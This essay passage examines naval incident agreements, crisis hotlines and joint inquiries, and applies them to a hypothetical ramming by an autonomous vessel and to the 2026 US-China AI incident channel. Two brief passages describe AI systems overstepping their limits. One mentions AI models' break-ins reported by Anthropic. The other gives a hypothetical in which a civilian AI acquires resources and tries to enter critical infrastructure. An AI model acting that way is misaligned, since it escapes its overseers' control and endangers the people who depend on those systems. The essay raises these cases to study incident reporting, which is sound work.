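The case of USS *Harlan County* shows how this worked when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the ship was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days and complained to the Soviet attaché, but two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement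 as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* records that the delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents, although it declined the more lavish entertainment.

Both navies changed their habits because of the reviews. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. This was a modest success, since the two sides didn't have to agree on what had happened in each encounter as long as the next year's encounters went better.

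Personal relations between the delegations helped the agreement work. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes how an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to the first review in 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel falsely told his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

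The system depends on crews reporting what they see, which they don't always do. The U.S. Navy order *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) warned that underreporting was weakening the American position at the annual consultations. It told commanders to report an encounter as a violation whenever they were in doubt.

### How much credit does the agreement deserve?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo doesn't explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one, so the figure is weak evidence for a precise claim about the agreement's effect.

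If the count is roughly right, the fall was probably too large to be chance. If incidents are independent, a year expected to have 100 would have fewer than 80 only about 2% of the time. But the agreement was not the only change in those two years. Nixon and Brezhnev approved nearly a dozen agreements at the Moscow summit in May 1972, during détente, a period of better relations. American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Winkler attributes the earlier incidents partly to the war and partly to the growth of the Soviet navy, both of which brought the two fleets closer together.

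Détente is the easier of these explanations to test, because it ended. By 1985 the superpowers had been on bad terms for at least five years, yet Lehman said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The Soviet navy hadn't shrunk in the meantime. The end of the Vietnam War is harder to rule out because, unlike détente, it was not reversed. The two navies may also have got used to each other.

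Comparing American encounters with British ones would help measure the agreement's effect, because the Royal Navy also met Soviet ships regularly but had no such agreement until 1986. If British encounters became safer at the same rate as American ones in the 1970s, less of the American improvement was due to the agreement. Britain and other allies evidently thought the agreement was worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members, including the United States, that signed one with the Soviets. The agreement probably made encounters safer, but the available evidence doesn't show by how much.

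### Two tests in the 1980s

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The American fleet commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything, they should "cut it out", and they did. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found them conciliatory and open about their conduct.

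This account comes from American officers, who were proud of the agreement, but it fits the Soviet navy's interests. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the Americans set it apart from the other Soviet services. At the 1980 review, Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

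The agreement led Soviet ships to behave better, but it did not reveal the truth about the airliner, because the Soviet government was hiding the fact that it had recovered the flight recorders. A navy can keep its promises about safe behaviour while its government hides the most important evidence about an incident.

The Black Sea bumping of 12 February 1988 was a different kind of dispute. Two American warships, USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were exercising innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a territorial sea peacefully, but the Soviet Union held that warships needed permission. Two Soviet frigates hit them after warning by radio that they had orders to strike, so both sides knew the collisions were deliberate.

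In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement that warships have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. The statement settled the legal question behind the collision, which an annual discussion of seamanship could not have done. That year the two militaries also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, modelled on the 1972 agreement. It covers unintentional entry into the other side's territory and hazardous interference with its command networks. Both matter more now that drones stray over borders and armies jam drones.

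The consultations continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, though sometimes with breaks of several years. The most recent publicly recorded meeting appears to be the one in Moscow on 25 May 2021, which the U.S. Navy announced in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The March 2022 order, issued two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, was still written as if more would follow. It is unclear whether any have.

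### Why agreements with China achieved less

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for meetings about safety at sea but, unlike the US-Soviet agreement, did not list forbidden acts. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The two countries held a special meeting under the agreement in September, more than five months after the collision.

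After the collision, the United States complained about dangerous flying, while China objected to the American plane being there at all. The collision happened over China's exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States holds that foreign militaries may gather intelligence in such zones, and China holds that it may restrict them. The Soviet Union, which had a global navy, mostly shared the American view. A review can get pilots to keep their distance, but that will not satisfy a government that wants the flights to stop.

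Pedrozo advised on the 1998 negotiations and opposed giving China an agreement like the Soviet one, partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige. Yet he writes that confrontations involving that navy fell significantly after 2001. Much of the harassment had moved to vessels outside the navy. In March 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships and three Chinese government vessels harassed the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable*. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing and then stopped in front of it. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) point out in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* that past talks on naval risk left out coastguards and similar forces.

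Uncrewed boats could become the next way around the rules, because if an agreement covers only crewed warships, a navy can harass its rival with uncrewed boats and still claim it has never broken the agreement.

In 2014, 21 countries, including the US and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out safe manoeuvres and standard signals. The US and China agreed a memorandum on rules of conduct the same year, drawing on the code, and added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Neither the code nor the memorandum is legally binding. Chinese warships have still come dangerously close to American ones, including in the South China Sea in 2018 and the Taiwan Strait in 2023.

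The weak legal status is probably not the main problem, because no court enforced the Soviet agreement either. Shugart argues that China deliberately makes encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near its coast. If so, a safety agreement would take away a tactic that China finds useful. He also says that Chinese officials treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour. China cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In 1980, by contrast, the American delegation went to Moscow because it had complaints to raise.

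### Proposals for machines

The 2014 memorandum and the code appear to exclude uncrewed vessels because of how they define a warship. The memorandum discourages captains from shining a laser at the other side's sailors but has no equivalent guidance on blinding a machine's cameras or jamming its control link. Its communication rules also depend on somebody answering the radio on the usual frequencies, which an uncrewed vessel may not be equipped to do.

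Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and question each other about a machine's behaviour. They argue that a rival could check compliance just by watching.

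Prize law, like the 1972 agreement, may offer a precedent for uncrewed systems. It governed the capture of ships in wartime, when a captain might be out of contact with his government for months. Privateers, the private ships licensed to take part, usually had to post a bond, and a court examined their captures afterwards. A government could therefore hold someone responsible without controlling every decision at sea. The owner of an autonomous boat could be in a similar position.

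Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. In the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to obey the rules exposed itself to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Horowitz and Scharre therefore want rules that states have an interest in keeping. For example, every state could declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If all of them kept to this, no machine would start a battle. But a boat whose software misclassified a signal flare as gunfire could fire first even though it was programmed to follow the rule.

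They also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. A marking could show B's crew whether to expect an answer from an operator, but A could lie, and a vessel that switches between remote control and autonomy would have to keep changing its lights. They warn that a marking that people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no marking.

Shugart's measures are closer to existing practice. The United States could unilaterally announce that it will apply the 2014 rules to uncrewed craft, negotiate small amendments with China, or seek a fuller agreement. Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS lists what a fuller agreement might contain, including working radio frequencies for uncrewed craft and a promise not to blind their navigation sensors or interfere with their control systems. Either side could suspend most of the measures at any time, which would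 make the agreement easier to sign but less dependable in a crisis. If one side announced a suspension, the other would at least learn something from the announcement.

The fuller agreement would also include Shugart's "gone rogue" warning. Sailors already have a rough equivalent. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as required shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. An uncrewed vessel could switch on these lights automatically and broadcast the same message by radio. Whether it would have given this warning before the ramming depends on what went wrong.

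| Cause of the ramming | Would the vessel signal a loss of control? |
|---|---|
| The steering jams or the control link fails | Probably, if the vessel can detect the fault |
| The software fails to recognise B's ship | No, because the software detects nothing wrong |
| An outsider feeds it a false position | Only if it detects the false signals |
| A local commander sends it without authority | No, unless the commander wants a cover story |
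| A's navy orders a close pass that goes wrong | Probably not until it is too late |
| A's navy orders the ramming | Only as a deception |

The signal would work best for mechanical and communication failures, which are already the easiest to explain. An operator ashore might notice a software error and send the warning by hand, but only if they were watching. B could also trigger an automatic signal by jamming the link, and A would then accuse B of causing the collision.

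Sharing the results of accident investigations is a less developed idea. The 2024 report raises the question of how states might do it, but its headline recommendations include no procedure. A could start by telling B which vessels had the fault, what conditions triggered it and when the repair would be finished. B's captains could use that information to stay safe even before they knew whether to believe A's explanation, and later encounters would show whether the vessels behaved as A had said.

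Little work has gone into confidence-building for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Founders Pledge quotes a participant at a workshop on the subject who believed that more person-hours went into it that day than in all the time before. Shugart told Breaking Defense that negotiations are "likely to be a tough slog" and that China may not help much.

### A captain and a program

The 1972 agreement was written for ships with captains who were responsible for them. When the Soviet navy decided to stop some form of harassment, it could order its captains to stop and punish those who didn't. Captains also had their own reasons to be careful, since a collision could kill them or end their careers. An autonomous vessel has no captain aboard to face those risks. Its owner risks money and embarrassment, while the crew of a rival's ship may risk their lives, so the two sides no longer share equally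 the danger that made both navies want an agreement.

One advantage of software over captains is that A can install a correction on every vessel in its fleet. If the Soviet navy disciplined one reckless officer, the next might be just as reckless. But because A's vessels all run the same software, they also share any fault that A hasn't corrected.

B could check the correction without seeing any of A's code. Suppose A has 100 patrol vessels and each meets one of B's ships every day, for a total of 36,500 encounters a year. If the software misreads a ship once in 1,000 encounters, B would face about 37 dangerous encounters a year, close to Pedrozo's figure for both superpowers after 1972. Checking the correction would take about 3,000 trouble-free encounters, which the fleet would have in a month. A would need the same number of tests to find such a fault.

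This is the strongest argument for copying the old agreement. A similar agreement would let B's fleet commander regain some confidence from B's own observations, even if the two governments never agreed on why the first collision happened. But the count would have to start again whenever A changed the software significantly, and a month of observations in calm weather would reveal little about a fault that appears only in fog. The agreement also wouldn't protect B against a government that behaves well for years and then orders an attack.

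The wording would also have to change. A captain can interpret "well clear" using experience and common sense, but a programmer has to turn it into something a machine can calculate. Fixed distances, which the Soviets wanted in 1972, would be easier to program and easier for both sides to measure. The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2017, also argued that they could help with crewed aircraft when a pilot's intent is unclear. But the American objections still have some merit. Pedrozo feared that China would use distance rules to push surveillance ships away from its coast. B could also exploit a fixed distance by sailing towards A's vessels to herd them wherever it liked.

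Even a well-drafted version might not apply to the ramming, which happened in waters that both A and B claim. The 1972 agreement does not cover territorial seas, so B could say that the vessel was trespassing in B's waters and that the rules did not apply. A and B would need to agree in advance that the rules apply throughout the disputed area and that following them does not weaken either side's claim to it.

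## What can a hotline settle after an incident?

State A will probably have to talk to state B long before it knows why its patrol vessel rammed B's ship. The usual tool is a hotline, a standing communication channel between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Through a hotline, A can send a message quickly, show that it came from A's government, and explain itself in private, but it cannot prove that the explanation is true. How much that matters depends on what A says, because B can check some statements within minutes and others only with A's records, if at all.

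### The link between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegraph, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

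The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried text rather than speech, using teleprinters, machines that print messages arriving over a wire. Text gave the translators time and left a record. Each government encrypted its messages with key tapes that it used only once, and delivered matching tapes to the other through its embassy. A message that decoded properly had therefore almost certainly come from the other government's terminal. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so they would notice a fault before they needed the line.

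The hotline was first put to serious use in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS *Liberty*, killing 34 people. The US sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an American intervention in the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt's president.

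Johnson's message helped Soviet officers interpret an aircraft movement that they could already see. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so the officers would have known within a few hours if he had lied and the aircraft had attacked anyone. The cause of the attack on the *Liberty* was much harder to establish. Israel said that it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, and some survivors and former American officials never believed it.

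Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer. Each leader at least knew that the other had authorized the threat.

### Reporting an incident before explaining it

In September 1971 the two governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. It requires each to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must also give immediate notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create the same risk. Each must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

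The word "unexplained" would be especially useful after the ramming. If the duty covered only accidents, officials could wait until investigators had decided that the ramming was one. A government that reports an incident as unexplained can speak before it knows the cause, without giving an account it may have to withdraw, as Anthropic did with its first account of its models' break-ins. The 1971 duty wouldn't cover the ramming, though, because no nuclear weapon was involved.

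An early message can address the immediate danger after an incident even if the cause remains in dispute. In October 1986, an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic near Bermuda. The next day, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. American forces could watch the submarine and measure radiation for themselves. Some Soviet officers later blamed a collision with an American submarine, which the US Navy denied.

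The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up, made such messages routine. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notifications in agreed formats, mostly about missile launches and arms control. Leaders rarely need to take part. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

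Regular use of a hotline makes an urgent message more likely to reach someone who understands it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

In 2013 the US and Russia also agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents. The agreement may be the closest precedent for an AI hotline, because software does the damage and governments often dispute who was behind it. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The warning arrived quickly and privately, but Russia still denies responsibility.

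### Calls that China did not answer

After the EP-3 collision off Hainan in April 2001, American officials reportedly tried for about 12 hours to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. A presidential hotline had existed since 1998, according to Ruhl, but the two militaries had no direct telephone link until 2008.

The second link did not help in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later complained that the US had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had said publicly that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. American officials maintained that it was a surveillance balloon, but some came to think that winds had carried it off its intended path. China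 might have gained something by discussing the balloon's course, since that part of its account was probably true.

Freeman, an American specialist on China, says such silences occur because Chinese officials wait for the leadership to settle its position before they talk to foreigners. An officer who explained an incident in the first hour could contradict the explanation that the leaders chose later. If Freeman is right, better equipment will not solve the problem. The leadership would have to authorise someone in advance to give a limited set of facts, such as whether a vessel is Chinese and whether it is under control.

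China has sometimes been willing to talk. In October 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military link to assure his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that no attack was coming and that he would call ahead if one were. Milley later testified that China asked on 31 December for another call, which took place on 8 January. The request suggests that the Chinese side found the first call useful, but the second took eight days to arrange even though both militaries were willing.

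Milley could not prove that his promise was sincere, and a country planning a surprise attack might have made the same one. But the Chinese were worried about a particular period, and each quiet day gave them some evidence that he had told the truth. Waiting would not help B test A's account of a ramming that had already happened.

The purpose of the calls also differed. In 2020 the US was offering reassurance, while in 2001 and 2023 China would have had to explain its own conduct or listen to a complaint. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, and Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are secret, so the public ones may not be typical. If the pattern does hold, a hotline is least dependable when a country has to explain what its machine did.

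### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments published separate texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one in full.

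| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". This makes no practical difference as long as officials treat the terms as synonyms. But if American officials came to reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced models, Beijing could think the arrangement covers the fairly simple program steering a patrol boat when Washington thinks it doesn't.

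It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, which might loosely count as an exchange, but neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue itself. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November, still describes the next dialogue only as set for November.

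Most of the practical arrangements were also still not public in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had described a way for each government to notify the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American proposal before the summit covered incidents that amount to national security threats. But the White House fact sheet on the deal doesn't define an incident.

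*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, identifies the same gaps and attributes them partly to a lack of time before the summit. It lists what the next talks needed to settle, starting with which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. The governments would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The last would be the hardest to agree on, because penalising a side for not reporting an incident requires someone to establish that the incident occurred and that the side knew about it.

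Neither text mentions military systems. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A patrol vessel's turn is hardly a major military operation, so A could keep the promise about major operations and still have the collision.

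The US and Chinese militaries hold separate talks on crisis communication. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on it as soon as possible. Their officials discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Later that month, officers meeting in Shanghai reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

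If the ramming involved China and the US, the navies would probably talk first, because a ship had been hit and nobody knew whether software was responsible. The AI channel might become relevant days later, when engineers found a fault. By then, officers on one channel and economic officials on the other might be giving different explanations, and the rival would wonder which to believe. The governments could avoid this by each naming one office to handle any incident that software might have helped cause.

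### Proposals for an AI hotline

Ruhl had proposed such a channel two years before the summit. It would cover military and civilian AI, and the governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. In one of his examples, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. In another, China has only minutes to work with the US after learning that a civilian AI developed in a third country is acquiring resources and trying to enter critical infrastructure.

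He would add an agreement modelled on the 1971 one. Besides reporting incidents, each side could give notice of major AI training runs or new AI-enabled military systems. Prior notice could help with attribution. If A had announced that it was sending a new type of autonomous vessel to disputed waters, B would at least know what kind of machine had hit its ship. But militaries often want to keep new systems secret, and a rival could use the announcement to prepare countermeasures.

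The swarm example also depends on the owner finding out quickly, because A cannot report that its vessel has gone wrong until someone at A notices. Melanie Sisson warns that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an autonomous attack was intended, and her warning applies to both sides.

The 2026 channel is closer to Ruhl's idea than some specialists thought possible. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) for regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining and perhaps a commitment to get in touch about urgent developments. They thought it unrealistic to expect the talks to produce the crisis-management mechanism that the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, with red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation.

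Their caution came partly from an American and Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. A similar mismatch would be worse on a hotline. If A's engineer reported that the vessel's classifier had failed, B's duty diplomat might not know what to ask. If A had a diplomat on the line instead, that person might not be able to answer questions from B's engineer. Each side would need both kinds of people on duty, or at least a list of whom to call.

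Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. Shared criteria would also make a failure to call more informative, just as a missing log is more informative when the two sides have agreed to share logs.

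### False reassurance

A government can lie on a secure line as easily as anywhere else. An official can also pass on a lie without knowing it. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that the Soviet Union would place no offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin's government had not told him that it was already sending them. Similarly, the officer who calls B after the ramming may sincerely repeat a false account from A's navy.

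When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter sent a protest over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied over the hotline that the Afghan government had invited Soviet forces, even though they had just killed the head of that government. Carter publicly called the reply untrue and said that week's events had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything before them. The invasion would have damaged relations anyway, but Brezhnev's explanation gave Carter another reason to distrust him.

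False reassurance is more dangerous when the listener believes it. If A had ordered the ramming as the first step in seizing the disputed waters, it could call B, blame the software, and keep B's navy in port for a few crucial hours. A hotline can still be useful, since B can listen without standing down. But B's leaders need to know in advance which statements should change their orders and which should only be recorded.

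In the earlier calculation, B put the chance that A was hostile at 43% after one unexplained ramming. Suppose a well-meaning A would call within an hour to report a malfunction 90% of the time, and a hostile A would do so 80% of the time. A call then lowers B's estimate only to about 40%, because a hostile A is nearly as likely to call as a well-meaning one. If no call comes within the hour, the estimate rises to about 60%.

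B learns much less from silence if A's officials always wait for their leaders. If a well-meaning A would stay silent for the first hour 70% of the time and a hostile A 75% of the time, an unanswered phone raises the estimate only to 45%. These figures are illustrative too, but B should probably consider whether A's officials usually wait for their leaders when interpreting an unanswered call.

B can learn more from a call that comes with a visible action. Suppose A promises to send all its nearby patrol vessels home and B sees them leave. If 80% of well-meaning states would do this but only 40% of hostile ones, B's estimate that A is hostile falls to 27%. B would still have reason for doubt, because withdrawal would hinder a hostile state that wants to follow up its attack but would matter little to one that wanted only a single collision.

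### The first hour after the ramming

Suppose another of A's patrol vessels is five nautical miles from B's damaged ship and, at 30 knots, could reach it in ten minutes. B's captain has to decide whether to fire on it, and an explanation that comes 12 hours later won't help. A should therefore use its first message to tell B what its vessels will do next, especially since it probably won't know enough yet to discuss the cause.

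| What A could say | What B could check in the first hour |
|---|---|
| "The vessel is ours" | Its markings and radar track, which usually agree |
| "We have stopped it" | Whether it stops and stays stopped |
| "Our other vessels are turning away from you" | Their courses on radar |
| "We are sending an unarmed rescue boat" | Its course and any visible weapons |
| "Someone may have fed it false position signals" | Whether B's own receivers recorded interference nearby |
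| "The software malfunctioned" | Almost nothing without A's records |
| "Nobody ordered this" | Almost nothing |

B can only partly check A's claim about false signals. Spoofing can affect one vessel but not another a mile away, so normal readings on B's receivers wouldn't prove A wrong. If B's receivers had also given wrong readings, A's claim would be more believable, though A could have sent the false signals itself.

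A could also break its promise without meaning to. If the control link is broken, an order to stop may not get through, and B would see the vessel still moving after A had said it was stopped. A would do better to report that it has sent the order and is waiting for confirmation. It could also give B permission to disable the vessel if it keeps coming. A's admirals would find this awkward, but it would let B's crew defend themselves without starting a second dispute.

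B can also use the line to tell A how close another uncrewed vessel may come before B fires, ask whether the operator still has control, and state where the injured sailors are. It should also ask A to preserve the vessel's data and software, and promise to leave any wreckage as it found it. Neither side could enforce such a request by telephone, but an investigator could later ask what each had done with the evidence after being warned.

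A can report the collision immediately as unexplained and give a time for its next call. A malfunction is the most tempting explanation to offer, because B's leaders may want to hear it and A's may want it to be true. But if A blames a malfunction in the first hour and then finds that a local commander sent the vessel, it has to withdraw an explanation it never had evidence for. Reporting immediately also avoids a delay like India's in 2022, when it took two days to publicly acknowledge the missile it had accidentally fired into Pakistan.

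## When have rivals accepted a shared account of an incident?

Once the immediate danger has passed, state B will want a fuller explanation of the ramming, and it has little reason to trust one that state A writes alone. The two states could investigate together, but governments have seldom done this. The Hague Convention of 1899 created a procedure for international commissions of inquiry, and WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only five reports, the last from 1962. UN bodies have run some of the other inquiries, and one side has run the rest, sometimes with help from friendly states.

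A government can accept an inquiry by agreeing with its findings, by agreeing on the physical facts while disputing the motive, or by paying compensation and dropping the dispute.

| Incident | Who investigated | Main evidence | Could they assign blame? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Five admirals, including one from each side | Testimony | Yes | Russia's admiral dissented, but Russia paid |
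| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | The UN's civil aviation body, twice | Flight recorders, but only from 1993 | No | Moscow hid the recorders, then released them |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The US Navy, then the UN's civil aviation body | The ship's recorded data | The navy could | Iran accepted most physical facts but not the motive |
| *Cheonan*, 2010 | South Korea, with foreign experts | Wreck and torpedo parts | Yes | North Korea rejected it |
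| Flight MH17, 2014 | Dutch safety investigators, then prosecutors from five countries | Flight recorders, wreckage, intercepted calls | Only the prosecutors | Russia rejected both |
| Sarin attack in Syria, 2017 | The UN and the chemical weapons watchdog | Samples and witnesses | Yes | Syria rejected it, and Russia ended the investigation |
| Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022 | India alone | Unpublished Indian records | Yes, its own officers | Pakistan rejected it |

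### Five admirals and a fishing fleet

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, and Admiral Rozhdestvensky was leading its Baltic fleet to the Far East. Russian agents had warned him of torpedo boats in European waters. One of his supply ships, the *Kamchatka*, fell behind with engine damage, fired on a Swedish vessel and several others, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. The admiral calculated that the attackers could reach him at about one in the morning.

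At about that time he met some thirty trawlers from the English port of Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. A green rocket alarmed his officers, though it was only a signal to the trawlers about which way to fish. Lookouts then saw a vessel without lights and took it for a torpedo boat. The Russians fired for 10 to 12 minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six, sinking a trawler and hitting their own cruiser *Aurora*. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers a little earlier, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

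Britain and Russia came close to war. France suggested a commission of inquiry, and the two governments signed its terms within five weeks. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied a senior naval officer, and those four chose an Austrian admiral as the fifth member. The five would decide by majority vote. Both governments promised to supply evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which allowed each to withhold some.

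Blame was the hardest point to negotiate. According to the Evening Post (1904), a New Zealand newspaper, the talks were in crisis for several days until Russia's foreign minister persuaded its admiralty to accept a compromise. The commission could blame anyone responsible, of whatever nationality, so the text did not imply that the culprits were Russian. The text also contained nothing about punishment, and The Spectator (1904) noted that Britain had to rely on a separate Russian assurance that the guilty would be punished.

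The commissioners' report came out in February 1905 and is printed in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905). A majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that opening fire was unjustifiable and that Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The commissioners thought that his lookouts might have mistaken the *Aurora* for an enemy. The Russian commissioner disagreed and maintained that hostile vessels had provoked the firing. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that the admiral had tried to spare those he recognised. They could not tell why the ships had kept firing to port. They ended by declaring that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or his humanity.

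That ending is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, but it probably made the report easier for Russia to accept. *The Russian Outrage* reports that the Daily Chronicle thought England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions, while the Daily Express called the report "political, not judicial". Russia paid about $300,000 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Dogger Bank Case*). It had offered to compensate the victims about two weeks before the report, while still denying responsibility (*North Sea Commission*, a newspaper dispatch from Paris), so the payment did not depend on Russia changing its mind about the torpedo boats. Rozhdestvensky kept his command and led the fleet to Tsushima, where it was destroyed that May.

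Russia also had a strong reason to settle, because it was losing one war and could not risk another. Britain's willingness to accept an unfavourable result was never really tested. When a rumour spread that the verdict would favour Russia, the public was furious, though people still admitted that England was "absolutely bound" by the report, according to *The North Sea Outrage*.

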